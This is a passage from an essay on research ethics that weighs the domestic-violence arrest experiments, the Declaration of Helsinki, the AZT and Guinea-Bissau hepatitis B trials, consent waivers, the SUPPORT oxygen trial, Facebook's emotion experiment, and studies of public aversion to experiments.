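American judges and lawyers had already considered when the justice system may experiment on people. The Federal Judicial Center's *Experimentation in the Law* (1981) is the work of a committee that Chief Justice Warren Burger appointed. The committee would normally consider an experiment only if it met four conditions:

- The present practice needs substantial improvement, or its effectiveness is doubtful.
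- There is significant uncertainty about the value of the alternative.
- No other practical method could resolve the uncertainty.
- The result will bear directly on whether to adopt the alternative.

The Minneapolis experiment seems to meet all four conditions. Comparing past cases would not have been a good substitute, because officers tended to arrest the suspects who worried or annoyed them most. The Milwaukee experiment also meets the conditions if a single experiment in another city left real doubt about compulsory arrest.

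Meeting these conditions makes an experiment worth considering, but the committee also required that the benefits clearly outweigh the harm to individuals, that no less harmful method would work, and that some harms be ruled out however much other people would gain. It thought that treating similar people differently always needs a justification, and an especially strong one when a lottery replaces a decision about the individual. The committee wrote that even if judges' sentences varied so much that they might as well be random, that alone would not justify assigning sentences by chance, because an honest attempt to fit the decision to the person is valuable in itself.

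This weakens the argument that Minneapolis officers already varied. An officer who never made arrests may still have been trying to do what was best for each couple, and in the experiment he had to follow a coloured form instead. But officers seldom learned what happened after they left, so they had little way of knowing whether their judgement was good. For the victim, a sincere decision that leaves her in danger is not obviously better than a random one. The committee allowed lotteries to replace individual judgement when existing practice seems harmful and the experiment is likely to improve future decisions, and there was a reasonable case that Minneapolis met both conditions.

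In Milwaukee, random assignment replaced a rule of compulsory arrest that treated everyone alike. The committee thought this could violate people's expectations and make the law seem unfair, even if the rule itself was somewhat arbitrary. Of two men who had committed the same kind of assault, one might spend the evening in a cell and the other at home. Only 24% of the victims interviewed knew that arrest was compulsory, so few could have been relying on it, but the city had the same obligation to them whether or not they knew.

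Sherman and Harris cite the committee's work as support for proceeding without consent. This is partly fair, since the committee accepted that some experiments in the justice system have to be compulsory. But it counted compulsion itself as a harm, which an experiment's benefits must outweigh along with any other harms. *Experimentation in the Law* (1981) was also written for people who run courts, probation, parole and prisons, whose decisions mainly affect the person in front of them. The committee distinguished an experiment's subjects from the general public, and it allowed harm to the public to be weighed more directly against the benefits. A victim of domestic violence does not fit either category well. The lottery did not assign her to anything, but she faced more of the danger than most subjects would. A reviewer should give her at least the protection the committee wanted for subjects,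 including a search for a less harmful design.

Some people would reject both experiments whatever the results. Lempert noted that anyone who thinks justice demands the arrest of abusers should consider the Minneapolis result irrelevant, because that reason for arrest does not depend on its effects. On this view, the lottery denied justice to every victim whose partner went free. The objection has some force in Milwaukee, where the city had adopted arrest as its rule. It has less in Minneapolis, because it would also apply to the ordinary police discretion that the lottery replaced.

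### Whether the results vindicate the experiments

A reviewer has to judge the decision to approve the Milwaukee experiment by what informed people had reason to believe in 1987. In the mortality study, the victims who went without the protection were less likely to die, but nobody could have known this at the time, so the result does not settle whether the decision was right. If deaths had instead been 64% higher after a warning, the officials would have made the same decision on the same evidence, and many people would now consider it a scandal.

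The later results do help show whether Lempert and other doubters were being reasonable or merely cautious. The benefit of arrest turned out to depend on the suspect, and in Milwaukee it faded within a year. Lempert, Sherman and Berk had all raised these possibilities in some form before the replications began. This supports the view that the doubt was real, which a result that nobody had given a reason to expect would not have done.

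The original Minneapolis experiment, with 314 cases and six months of follow-up, was too small and too short to reliably detect either harm to one group or a later reversal, yet states relied on it to justify arresting all suspects. Victims in six cities then bore the risks of further experiments, justified mainly by the benefit of better policy to other victims. According to Sherman and Harris, these replications had little effect on state laws or police practice. Before approving an experiment like these, a reviewer should ask the officials who control the policy which results would lead them to change it, and whether they would change it back if a larger study contradicted the first.

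## Proven protections and irreversible harm

In 1987, nobody knew whether the victims in Milwaukee would be safer after an arrest or a warning. The benefits of some other protections are much less uncertain. Investigators who withhold a vaccine known to prevent an infection can estimate in advance how many people in the control group will be infected as a result. Research rules are much stricter in such cases, especially when the harm is permanent.

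### The Helsinki rule

The best-known rule is in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of principles for medical research that the association first adopted in 1964. Researchers must test a new intervention against "the best proven intervention(s)". They may give a control group something less, or nothing at all, only if one of these conditions holds:

- No proven intervention exists.
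- They have "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons" for needing such a group, and its members will not face "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from missing the best proven intervention.

The rule has no exception for price or location. If a proven vaccine exists elsewhere, its absence from local clinics does not by itself justify an unprotected control group, even when the country cannot afford the vaccine. The Salk trial would satisfy the rule because no proven polio vaccine existed anywhere at the time.

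A methodological reason has to concern what the study can find out, so saving money does not count. The reason for using a placebo in Miller and Brody's antidepressant trial might qualify. But even a compelling reason is not enough if the control group could suffer serious or irreversible harm. In 2002 the association added a note that joined two similar conditions with "or", which let researchers rely on methodology alone. In 2008 it changed the "or" to "and", so that both conditions had to be met.

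A risk is "additional" if the person would not have faced it with the best proven intervention. This holds regardless of what the person would have faced outside the trial or how valuable the results are.

Harm also rules out the exception if it is either serious or irreversible. Investigators can often repair reversible harm by giving the control group the protection once the results favour it. When the harm is permanent, stopping the trial helps only the people who have not yet been harmed. Similarly, switching a safeguard back on does not restore a file that an AI agent has permanently deleted.

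The rule covers tests of a "new" intervention, so on a narrow reading it does not apply to a holdout, which tests an established protection. That reading would be perverse, because it would let researchers withhold a proven vaccine precisely because it was not new. The exception refers more broadly to the efficacy or safety of "an intervention", and a reviewer should read the whole rule that way. The association does want researchers to keep evaluating well-proven interventions, but they can often do so without a holdout, by comparing two doses or following up people who received the intervention.

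### AZT and the meaning of standard care

The phrase "best proven" was at the centre of a bitter dispute in the 1990s. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that the drug AZT cut the transmission of HIV from mother to baby from 25.5% to 8.3%. Women took the drug for weeks during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800 per woman, far more than most of the countries with the worst epidemics could afford. Researchers in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean began to test shorter, cheaper treatments, and many of their trials gave the control group a placebo.

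Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, objected in 1997 that no one could have run these trials in the United States, where AZT was already standard. They thought researchers should compare the short course with the long one. Harold Varmus, head of the US National Institutes of Health, and David Satcher, head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied that the women in the host countries would otherwise have received nothing. They argued that a comparison with the long course might show that the short one was worse, but not whether it worked well enough to justify its cost to a poor country.

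Both sides could claim that the control group should get standard care, but the defenders meant what people in that place normally received, while the critics meant the best treatment available anywhere. A local standard allows a sponsor to reduce what it owes participants by choosing a poorer country, whereas a universal standard can block research into cheaper treatments, which may be the research that poor countries need most. What local people receive can also differ from what local experts think they should receive, because a health service may fail to provide something it could afford.

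In early 1998, a trial in Thailand found that a short course of AZT reduced HIV transmission from 18.9% to 9.4%, and sponsors stopped giving placebos in related trials. The result was useful because more governments could afford the short course. But HIV infection is serious and irreversible, so the placebo trials would fail the present Helsinki rule no matter how good their methodological reasons were. The most persuasive argument for them is that they tested a new treatment that the host countries might be able to provide. Researchers can't make that argument when they withhold a cheap protection that already works.

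### The trial planned for Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025, the CDC awarded $1.6 million to the University of Southern Denmark for a trial of hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau, where nearly one person in five is infected. The virus can pass from mother to baby during birth and can later cause liver failure or cancer. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a first dose within 24 hours of birth, but babies in Guinea-Bissau get theirs at six weeks. In 2024, the government decided to add the birth dose to its vaccination schedule by 2028.

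News reports put the size of the trial at 14,000 newborns. The *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) from the Bandim Health Project, the Danish-Guinean research group that planned the trial, set a minimum of 14,500 and allowed up to 25,000 if the national programme had not yet begun. Each mother would draw a sealed envelope to determine her baby's group. All the babies would receive the usual vaccines against tuberculosis and polio, and half would also receive hepatitis B vaccine in their first week. Both groups would be due hepatitis B vaccine at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.

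The researchers wanted to know whether the birth dose had "non-specific effects", meaning effects on illnesses other than the one it targets. Their main outcome was death from any cause, or hospital admission with an infection, in the first 42 days. They also planned to check for eczema by age two and test the development of 500 children at age five. Earlier trials in Guinea-Bissau had found that a tuberculosis vaccine reduced deaths among small newborns by 38%, mostly by preventing deaths from other infections. Two observational studies from West Africa had suggested that hepatitis B vaccine, given later in infancy, might increase deaths, especially in girls. Nobody had run a trial of the birth dose's effect on overall health.

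The team would exclude any baby whose mother was a known carrier and vaccinate that baby at once. But Guinea-Bissau did not routinely test pregnant women, so few carriers would know they had the virus. An earlier survey had found it in about 15% of women. At that rate, a control group of 7,250 would include nearly 1,100 exposed babies.

The number of babies in the control group who would have caught the virus for lack of a birth dose is hard to estimate. CIDRAP's *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the risk of chronic infection as 90% for babies exposed at birth. WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* applies the 90% only to babies who become infected during birth, and estimates that about 2% of the country's children under five have the infection.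 If 2% of the control group caught it at birth, that would be 145 babies. WHO reports that the birth dose prevents 70–95% of such cases, so it would have spared roughly 100 to 140 of them. CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* reports that 15–25% of infected babies later die early of liver disease, which implies about 15 to 35 early deaths among those 100 to 140.

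This estimate could be too high, because some young children catch the virus after birth and the trial allowed up to a week for the first dose. It could also be several times too low. The Bandim researchers used an infection rate of 13% to plan a blood survey of one-year-olds in the trial.

The trial's results would have included few, if any, of these deaths. Critics quoted in Al Jazeera's *Why US-funded vaccine trial plan for babies in Guinea-Bissau caused outrage* pointed out that the effects of infection can appear long after the study's five years. A monitoring board would therefore have had almost no chance of noticing them in time to stop the trial.

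### Objections and the researchers' defence

The BMJ reported that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said the trial had been cancelled because it exploited a vaccine shortage, while the US health department insisted that it was going ahead. Guinea-Bissau's government suspended the trial in January 2026. Armando Sifna, the country's director general of public health, explained in NOTUS's *Guinea-Bissau Suspends U.S.-Backed Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Pending Review* that the national ethics committee, which had approved the trial in November, lacked the technical resources to judge it. The Guardian's *‘It’s the sovereignty of the country’* found no sign that the researchers had sought ethical approval in Denmark or the United States, although the Declaration of Helsinki requires it in both the sponsoring and host countries.

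In its statement of 13 February, WHO argued that the trial would expose babies to serious and possibly irreversible harm by withholding a vaccine with three decades of evidence behind it, with no credible sign of danger to justify this. It also thought the results would be unreliable, because families and the staff who enrolled them would know which babies had received the vaccine. At the very least, it expected the researchers to test mothers and vaccinate the babies of those who were infected.

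The Bandim Health Project answered the next day in its *Response to WHO Statement* (2026). It agreed that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B and said that the trial would measure the vaccine's overall effect on health, which no randomized trial had done. It also said that no child would get fewer vaccines than national policy provided and half would get an extra one, so the trial would reduce the number of babies exposed to infection. Only 15 of 47 African countries give the birth dose, according to the protocol, so the result could matter well beyond Guinea-Bissau.

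The researchers defended their reading of the Helsinki rule in *A Statement on Ethical Questions*, noting that people had argued about "best proven" since the HIV trials of the 1990s. They held that research must not deprive participants of anything they would otherwise receive but must also be able to answer questions that matter locally. This is a serious position, close to the one Varmus and Satcher took, but it fits badly with the wording of the rule, which measures additional risk against the best proven intervention. Even the local reading only partly supports the researchers, because the government had already decided that babies should get the birth dose, and practice lagged behind that policy as well as WHO's advice.

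The researchers chose not to test mothers because the country could not guarantee treatment to those who tested positive. That is a real difficulty for the mothers, but a baby can benefit from vaccination whether or not the mother gets treatment. The researchers seem to have accepted this elsewhere in the protocol, where they planned a separate finger-prick survey of about 250 women who had just given birth and promised to offer the vaccine to the baby of anyone who tested positive.

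### From revision to cancellation

In February the foreign minister said of the trial, "It's not going to happen, period." The researchers nevertheless revised it. The *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) of 4 August added a placebo and tests of mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the revision in July. A university committee in Denmark gave a favourable opinion on 30 September, and the dean of health sciences gave formal approval a week later.

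The trial still needed the government's permission. EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026) reports that the health minister denied on 13 October that the ministry had authorized the study. On 19 October, police searched Bandim's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines, but stressed that the seizure did not mean anything was wrong with them. Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, the lead researcher, then said that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. He called this a "significant setback" for African science, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026).

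Newborns in Guinea-Bissau may get the vaccine sooner than expected. WHO's representative there told the BBC that officials were considering introducing the birth dose in the first quarter of 2027, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026).

### When a lottery withholds something

In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026), the Bandim Health Project denied that the study withheld the vaccine from some children. WHO said the design did withhold it and added that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". The two organisations do not disagree about the numbers. The table shows how many of 14,500 babies would be infected at birth if the risk without a birth dose is 2% and the dose prevents 70% of infections.

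| Who gets the birth dose | Infected babies |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no trial) | 290 |
| Half (the trial) | About 190 |
| Everyone enrolled | About 90 |

The researchers concluded that the trial had saved 100 babies because they compared it with the top row, while their critics used the bottom row and concluded that 100 babies had been infected unnecessarily.

People denied a proven protection in a trial can have a complaint even if they are no worse off than they would have been with no trial. If a volunteer lifeguard on an unguarded beach rescued every second swimmer in trouble, in order to learn how many would have reached the shore alone, more people would survive than if the lifeguard had stayed at home. The swimmers left without help would still have a complaint, because the lifeguard was there and could have rescued them too.

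If the lifeguard could reach only one of two swimmers, tossing a coin would be fair. If Bandim had been able to get only 7,250 doses, half the babies would have gone without however it chose between them, so choosing by envelope would have withheld no doses. Austin Bradford Hill defended the streptomycin trial on the same grounds, that there was too little of the drug to treat everyone.

A reviewer can check whether a shortage is real by imagining the same experiment with the same staff, money and supplies, but without random assignment. If everyone enrolled could then have the protection, the control group is going without it because of the random assignment, not a shortage. In Bissau, the team would have had hepatitis B vaccine on the ward while giving the control babies other vaccines. It had committed to keeping all three vaccines available every day at the main hospital. The CDC grant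 alone came to about $110 per newborn, far more than the price of a dose.

Three Democratic members of Congress complained that the CDC should have spent the money on vaccinating babies. A national programme needs refrigeration, trained midwives and a way to reach babies born at home. The CDC had no obvious duty to provide all that, and a research grant of this size would not pay for it indefinitely. But the researchers had already solved these practical problems for the babies they planned to enrol.

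Perhaps without the lottery there would have been no grant, and so no vaccine for anyone. In that case, the shortage within the trial was a condition of the funding, which the funder could have changed. If a sponsor's own conditions counted as scarcity, any sponsor could create a shortage by refusing to pay for more than half the doses.

The AZT trials fail the same check if the sponsors could have bought the long course for the few hundred women in each control group. But those trials did test a possible way to end the wider shortage, a treatment that more countries could afford. The Guinea-Bissau trial would not have changed the price or supply of hepatitis B vaccine.

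A trial that relies on a shortage also gives its investigators a reason to hope the shortage continues. In *hepatitis b vaccine at birth*, the Bandim Health Project described the years before the national programme as a "unique window of opportunity". Enrolment would end when the programme began, so starting the programme early could have left the trial with too few participants. There is no evidence that the researchers tried to delay the programme, and they promised to help introduce it. But the government was interested in starting in early 2027, which suggests that the 2028 start date was less fixed than the researchers assumed when they designed the trial.

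If the country could not supply every hospital at once, it could have made better use of the unavoidable delay by choosing the order at random, as the city could with its new cameras. Comparing early hospitals with late ones would have required sites across the country, because one of the four planned sites in and around Bissau had about 8,000 births a year and the other three had 1,900 combined.

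### Doubt about a different outcome

The researchers' best argument was that equipoise requires doubt only about whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its harms overall, not about whether it prevents its target infection. This is correct, and it could matter here. On the assumptions used above, the birth dose prevents about 2 to 5 premature deaths per 1,000 babies, most of them decades later. According to the protocol, 14 per 1,000 babies die in their first six weeks. If the vaccine increased those deaths by a quarter, it would cause 3 or 4 deaths per 1,000, which might cancel out its benefit.

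Experts would need some reason to think this was happening. The evidence for harm came mainly from observational studies of doses given later in infancy, which could easily mislead because families who get their babies vaccinated on time differ from those who don't. Many of the findings on non-specific effects also came from the Bandim researchers themselves. Other Danish scientists have accused them of withholding evidence that did not fit their theory, and an Al Jazeera report carried by the Dominican Republic Post describes a newspaper investigation that found they had not publicized a trial of another vaccine that showed no effect.

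The protocol also treated a beneficial effect as possible. If an unknown effect is as likely to help as to harm, it does not change the best estimate of which option is better, and the known benefit still favours vaccination. Clinical equipoise would require a reasonable minority of experts to think the hidden harm probably outweighed the known benefit. To show that opinion was divided, the researchers pointed out that some critics accused them of depriving babies of a vital vaccine and others of exposing babies to a dangerous one. But as Freedman argued about Laetrile, public controversy does not show that people who know the evidence disagree.

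Testing mothers would have separated the two outcomes, because the team could then have vaccinated every baby whose mother was infected and randomized only the others, for whom the birth dose prevents much less. The revised protocol moved toward this, though some risk would have remained. ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a computer model of American babies whose mothers had tested negative, in which delaying the first dose to two months increased chronic infections by 19% over 20 years. Babies in Guinea-Bissau would have waited only until six weeks, but they live where far more people carry the virus.

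A committee might reasonably have accepted that smaller risk if there had been good evidence of non-specific harm, but the risk in the original design was much larger. Doubt about eczema or deaths from other infections was a reason to study those outcomes, but it did not justify leaving the babies of infected mothers exposed to a virus that everyone agreed the vaccine would usually stop.

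## Who has agreed to bear the risk

Research rules normally require informed consent. Researchers explain a study's purpose, what it involves, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and the person then agrees freely and can leave later without penalty. A newborn cannot agree to go without a vaccine, so the trial in Guinea-Bissau would have needed a parent's permission. When a city switches off speed cameras, it has no way to ask everyone who might cross the road beside one. But the rules have exceptions, and many experiments on shared protections either rely on one or fall outside the rules altogether.

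### When researchers need not ask

US federal rules allow a research ethics committee to waive consent for a study that poses no more than minimal risk. The committee must also find that asking everyone would make the study impracticable, and that waiving consent will not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must tell people about the study afterwards.

A study can be impracticable for reasons other than cost. Vogt, Heck and colleagues note in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that committees customarily waive consent for low-risk trials if asking for consent would make the results a poor guide to how a policy works in practice. For example, a trial limited to patients who volunteer may not show whether a safety poster protects all of a hospital's patients.

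Minimal risk is harder to define. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* quotes the US definition, under which the risks of a study must be "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life". This definition fits premature babies badly, because a baby born at 25 weeks may die on any ordinary day. Almost any trial poses minimal risk compared with that baby's own daily life, but hardly any does compared with a healthy baby's, even if the trial makes no difference to the premature baby's chances. A more useful measure is how much risk the study adds to what the person would otherwise face. For someone in a holdout, the added risk is all the risk the protection would have removed.

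Since 1996, US rules have allowed some emergency research without prior consent, for example on patients in cardiac arrest, even when the risk is much more than minimal. The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, there must be no time to get consent from the patient or a representative, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and announce the study publicly. A holdout would rarely qualify, because people are unlikely to benefit from losing a working protection.

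Researchers sometimes enrol people in a trial before asking for their consent. The SafeBoosC III trial tested a monitor that measures oxygen in the brains of extremely premature babies. Its protocol, *Cerebral near-infrared spectroscopy monitoring versus treatment as usual for extremely preterm infants*, warns that parents may struggle to understand a study and decide freely in the first hours after such a birth. Hospitals could therefore seek approval to ask for consent afterwards, or to enrol every baby whose parents did not object. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that the American public generally accepted trials that seek consent after random assignment. But the survey described a common food supplement, and people might be less willing to accept this for a treatment that could injure them. Parents who refuse later can take their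 baby out of the trial, but it may already have caused harm.

Other experiments assign whole hospitals, schools or districts at random, so individuals have no practical way to opt out. Political scientists have run such experiments since the 1920s, according to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*. In an early one in Chicago, the investigator randomly chose which districts would receive information about registering and encouragement to vote. Usually someone in charge, such as a hospital director or a mayor, gives permission for the whole group. That person can refuse a bad study but cannot consent for the people it might hurt. Public meetings can reveal dangers the researchers have missed, but a majority at a meeting has no more right than a mayor to accept a risk for the few people most exposed to it.

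*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes six ethical problems that Stéphane Baele identified in development economics experiments. They include the failure to seek consent and the question of what researchers owe people harmed by an experiment. Someone who never agreed to a risk has a particularly strong claim to compensation if it harms them, so a committee that waives consent could reasonably require the investigators to set money aside for this.

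### Random assignment within accepted practice

Investigators who compare options already in use can argue that they add no risk, since people would have received one of the options anyway. SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for extremely premature babies, became the best-known test of this argument. Decades after the oxygen trials of the 1950s, doctors still did not know what level would best protect these babies' sight without increasing deaths.

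*Comparative effectiveness research* describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 babies to one of two targets for oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The targets were 85–89% and 91–95%, both reportedly within the range that hospitals used. Parents gave consent before the birth. In the results, published in 2010, 19.9% of babies in the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group. With about 650 babies in each group, the lower target led to roughly 24 more deaths. Among the survivors, 8.6% of the lower group had severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% of the higher group.

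In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the federal rules, told the investigators that their consent forms had failed to describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. One form had told parents that because all the treatments were standard care, there was no predictable increase in risk. *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* reports that the investigators, the editor of the journal that published the results, many bioethicists and the heads of government funding agencies defended the consent procedure. They argued that no additional risks were foreseeable, since every baby received a level of oxygen within usual care.

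The defenders may be right that joining the trial did not worsen a baby's overall prospects, as far as anyone could tell beforehand. *Comparative effectiveness research* says there was no evidence at the time that survival differed within this range. But the investigators ran the trial because the choice of target might affect babies' eyesight. A parent could care a great deal about that choice, and different parents might weigh blindness against death differently.

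A trial can stay within accepted practice and still change a baby's care. Suppose a hospital would normally have aimed for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%. In the trial, the same baby would be randomly assigned a target of 85–89% or 91–95%. Both targets might be accepted practice somewhere, but the baby would have received neither outside the trial.

Whether the investigators should have foreseen extra deaths is more debatable. The trial's main outcome combined death with severe eye disease, which could suggest that they expected some, but combining the two also guards against a misleading result. A baby who dies early cannot develop eye disease, so an oxygen target that killed babies might otherwise have appeared to protect their sight. Still, the history of oxygen restriction made extra deaths an obvious possibility, and the investigators could have told parents about it in one sentence.

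Some families later sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they could not show that the trial had caused their children's injuries. SUPPORT's results were averages, so they could not establish what had caused any one child's injuries. People harmed in an experiment may therefore have no legal remedy, even when its results show that it harmed someone.

*Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* discusses whether a study can count as minimal risk if its outcomes include serious impairments. It sometimes can, because the seriousness of an outcome matters less than how much the options might plausibly differ in causing it. A hospital could compare two fonts on a safety notice and count deaths, but patients would have no reason to worry about which font they got. In SUPPORT, the options could plausibly have differed enough to matter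 to a parent, so the risk should have been on the consent form even though both options were in ordinary use.

### Risks to people outside the experiment

Participants can accept a risk only for themselves. Suppose 10,000 customers of an email provider agree to go without a filter that blocks scam messages sent from hijacked accounts. Over the next month, criminals take over ten of the accounts and send 500 messages from each. The volunteers gave valid consent, but the 5,000 messages go to people who did not consent, some of whom may lose their savings. The victims in the arrest experiments were in a similar position, since the lottery determined how the police responded to someone else.

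Research rules may not cover these bystanders. US rules protect "human subjects", broadly, living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable information they use. Someone who only receives a scam message may fit neither description. A committee could follow the rules exactly, check that every volunteer understood the study, and never ask about the recipients.

If investigators can identify the bystanders in advance, they can ask for their consent too. A vaccine trial, for example, could ask the people a participant lives with. Usually investigators cannot identify the bystanders, and the reviewer should then treat the risk to them as one they have not consented to. The email provider could reduce that risk by letting unfiltered messages go only to other volunteers, or by holding each message until someone has checked it. If neither is possible, the volunteers' enthusiasm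 should not count in favour of the experiment.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Social media users in A/B tests have none of the protections given to research subjects, as *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes. The risk is usually minimal, since most tests compare things like the wording or format of a message. An experiment Facebook ran for a week in January 2012 attracted far more attention. It tested whether emotions spread between people online.

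Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Its software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. Each time the feed loaded, the software left out some of friends' positive posts for one group of users and some of their negative posts for another. The chance of omitting such a post ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts without regard to emotion.

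Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which only a very large sample could detect. The study measured what people wrote, which may not have matched how they felt.

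The paper, published in 2014, stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. That is hard to accept, because the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added a mention four months later, but even that would not have told users that the company might try to change their mood. Cornell University, where some of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes.

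*Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, in Nautilus, describes an intense backlash, after which Facebook apologised and promised to change how it reviewed such studies. Many critics saw the experiment as underhanded manipulation of people's feelings. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that experiments like this manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for the people in them. Even if the average effect was tiny, the effect on someone who was already depressed could have been larger.

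Facebook might also have learned much of what it wanted without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall, which affects the emotional content of people's posts, and found that rain in one city also affected the posts of friends in other cities where it was dry. Adam Kramer, who led the news feed experiment, was a coauthor. Ferrara and Yang observed a week of activity on Twitter and compared it with a statistical model of what users would have seen without contagion. Neither method controls what people see as cleanly as random assignment does, but a reviewer should have asked why these methods were not good enough for this question.

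The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook's experiment. She told *Nautilus* that launching the platform had radically changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their mental health, and nobody had called for a federal investigation. Yet people were outraged, she said, when Facebook randomly varied what users saw within roughly the normal range. *Marginal Revolution*'s "Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?" (2019) makes the same point by describing every change at Facebook as an A/B test in which one arm is never run. According to *Terracotta*, a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would, and learns less.

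Meyer argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that assigning the options at random imposes nothing unacceptable on anyone, and also produces knowledge, if certain conditions hold. Each option must be acceptable for everyone, neither can be known to be better or be preferred by the people who receive it, and temporary inequality must be tolerable.

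Facebook's experiment probably did not meet the first condition. Users might have objected just as strongly if the company had hidden cheerful posts from all of them to see whether they became gloomier. The argument also gives little support to holdouts like TikTok's and Meta's, which kept a safeguard from some users, unless it would have been acceptable to remove the safeguard from everyone. The argument is most persuasive when a company is choosing between two new versions of a protection and would otherwise pick one on a hunch.

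### Do people dislike experiments or their contents?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people condemn a comparison between two things they would accept separately. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, using scenarios from nine domains, including health care, self-driving cars and poverty relief. Each participant read about a decision to adopt policy A for everyone, adopt policy B for everyone, or compare the two by assigning people to them at random, and rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

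In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The director can print a list of safety precautions on the back of doctors' badges, display it on a poster in the treatment rooms, or randomly assign patients to one or the other. In one version of the experiment, all patients would get whichever method had the higher survival rate after a year. The table gives the average ratings from the original study, in which a different group rated each decision, and from a later study, in which the same people rated all three.

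| Decision | Separate groups (2019) | Same people (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Badge for everyone | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Poster for everyone | 4.35 | 4.13 |
| Random comparison | 2.74 | 3.33 |

Participants rated the experiment lowest in both studies, although it gave every patient one of two methods that people considered appropriate. Across the four studies in which Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, though the policy also applied to people without their consent. Another 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting itself, for example by saying that the director was treating patients as guinea pigs. Some participants seemed to assume that experts already knew, or should know,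 what worked. Health care staff reacted much like the public.

The effect did not appear in a scenario about basic income, and it shrank by about 30% in one where patients at a walk-in clinic already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn proposed the simpler explanation that people dislike an experiment because they dislike something in it. Their paper *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) describes a hypothetical experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments as such.

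Averages can hide this. Suppose Ann rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, Ben rates them the other way round, and both rate the experiment at 2. Each policy averages 3, so the experiment looks less popular than either, but Ann and Ben both prefer it to the policy they like less. On this view, each person's rating of the experiment should be compared with their own lower policy rating. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated those lower ratings for seven of the nine scenarios by pairing answers from different people. The average was 3.44 for the less acceptable policy and 3.48 for the experiment, so the apparent aversion disappeared. In the trio's own six studies, reported in *Critical condition* (2020), people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it.

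They had a different complaint about the hospital scenario. Only the description of the experiment mentioned both the badge and the poster, so only that description made the director seem to be depriving patients of a cheap measure that might save their lives. A reader might well ask why the hospital couldn't use both.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. They asked 1,955 people to rate A, B and the experiment together, so they could identify each person's lower-rated policy directly. In the hospital scenario, the lower-rated policy averaged 3.63 and the experiment 3.33, and 27% of participants called the experiment inappropriate while accepting both policies. The experiment was also rated below people's lower-rated policy in three of the other four scenarios, but above it in the one about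 self-driving cars.

This shows that some people object to an experiment more than to any of the options it compares. It also partly answers the complaint about the missing poster, because participants could now see that choosing badges for everyone meant forgoing posters. But the study also found plenty of support for experiments. In the hospital scenario, 46% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 59% ranked it best, even though its average rating was lower than either drug's.

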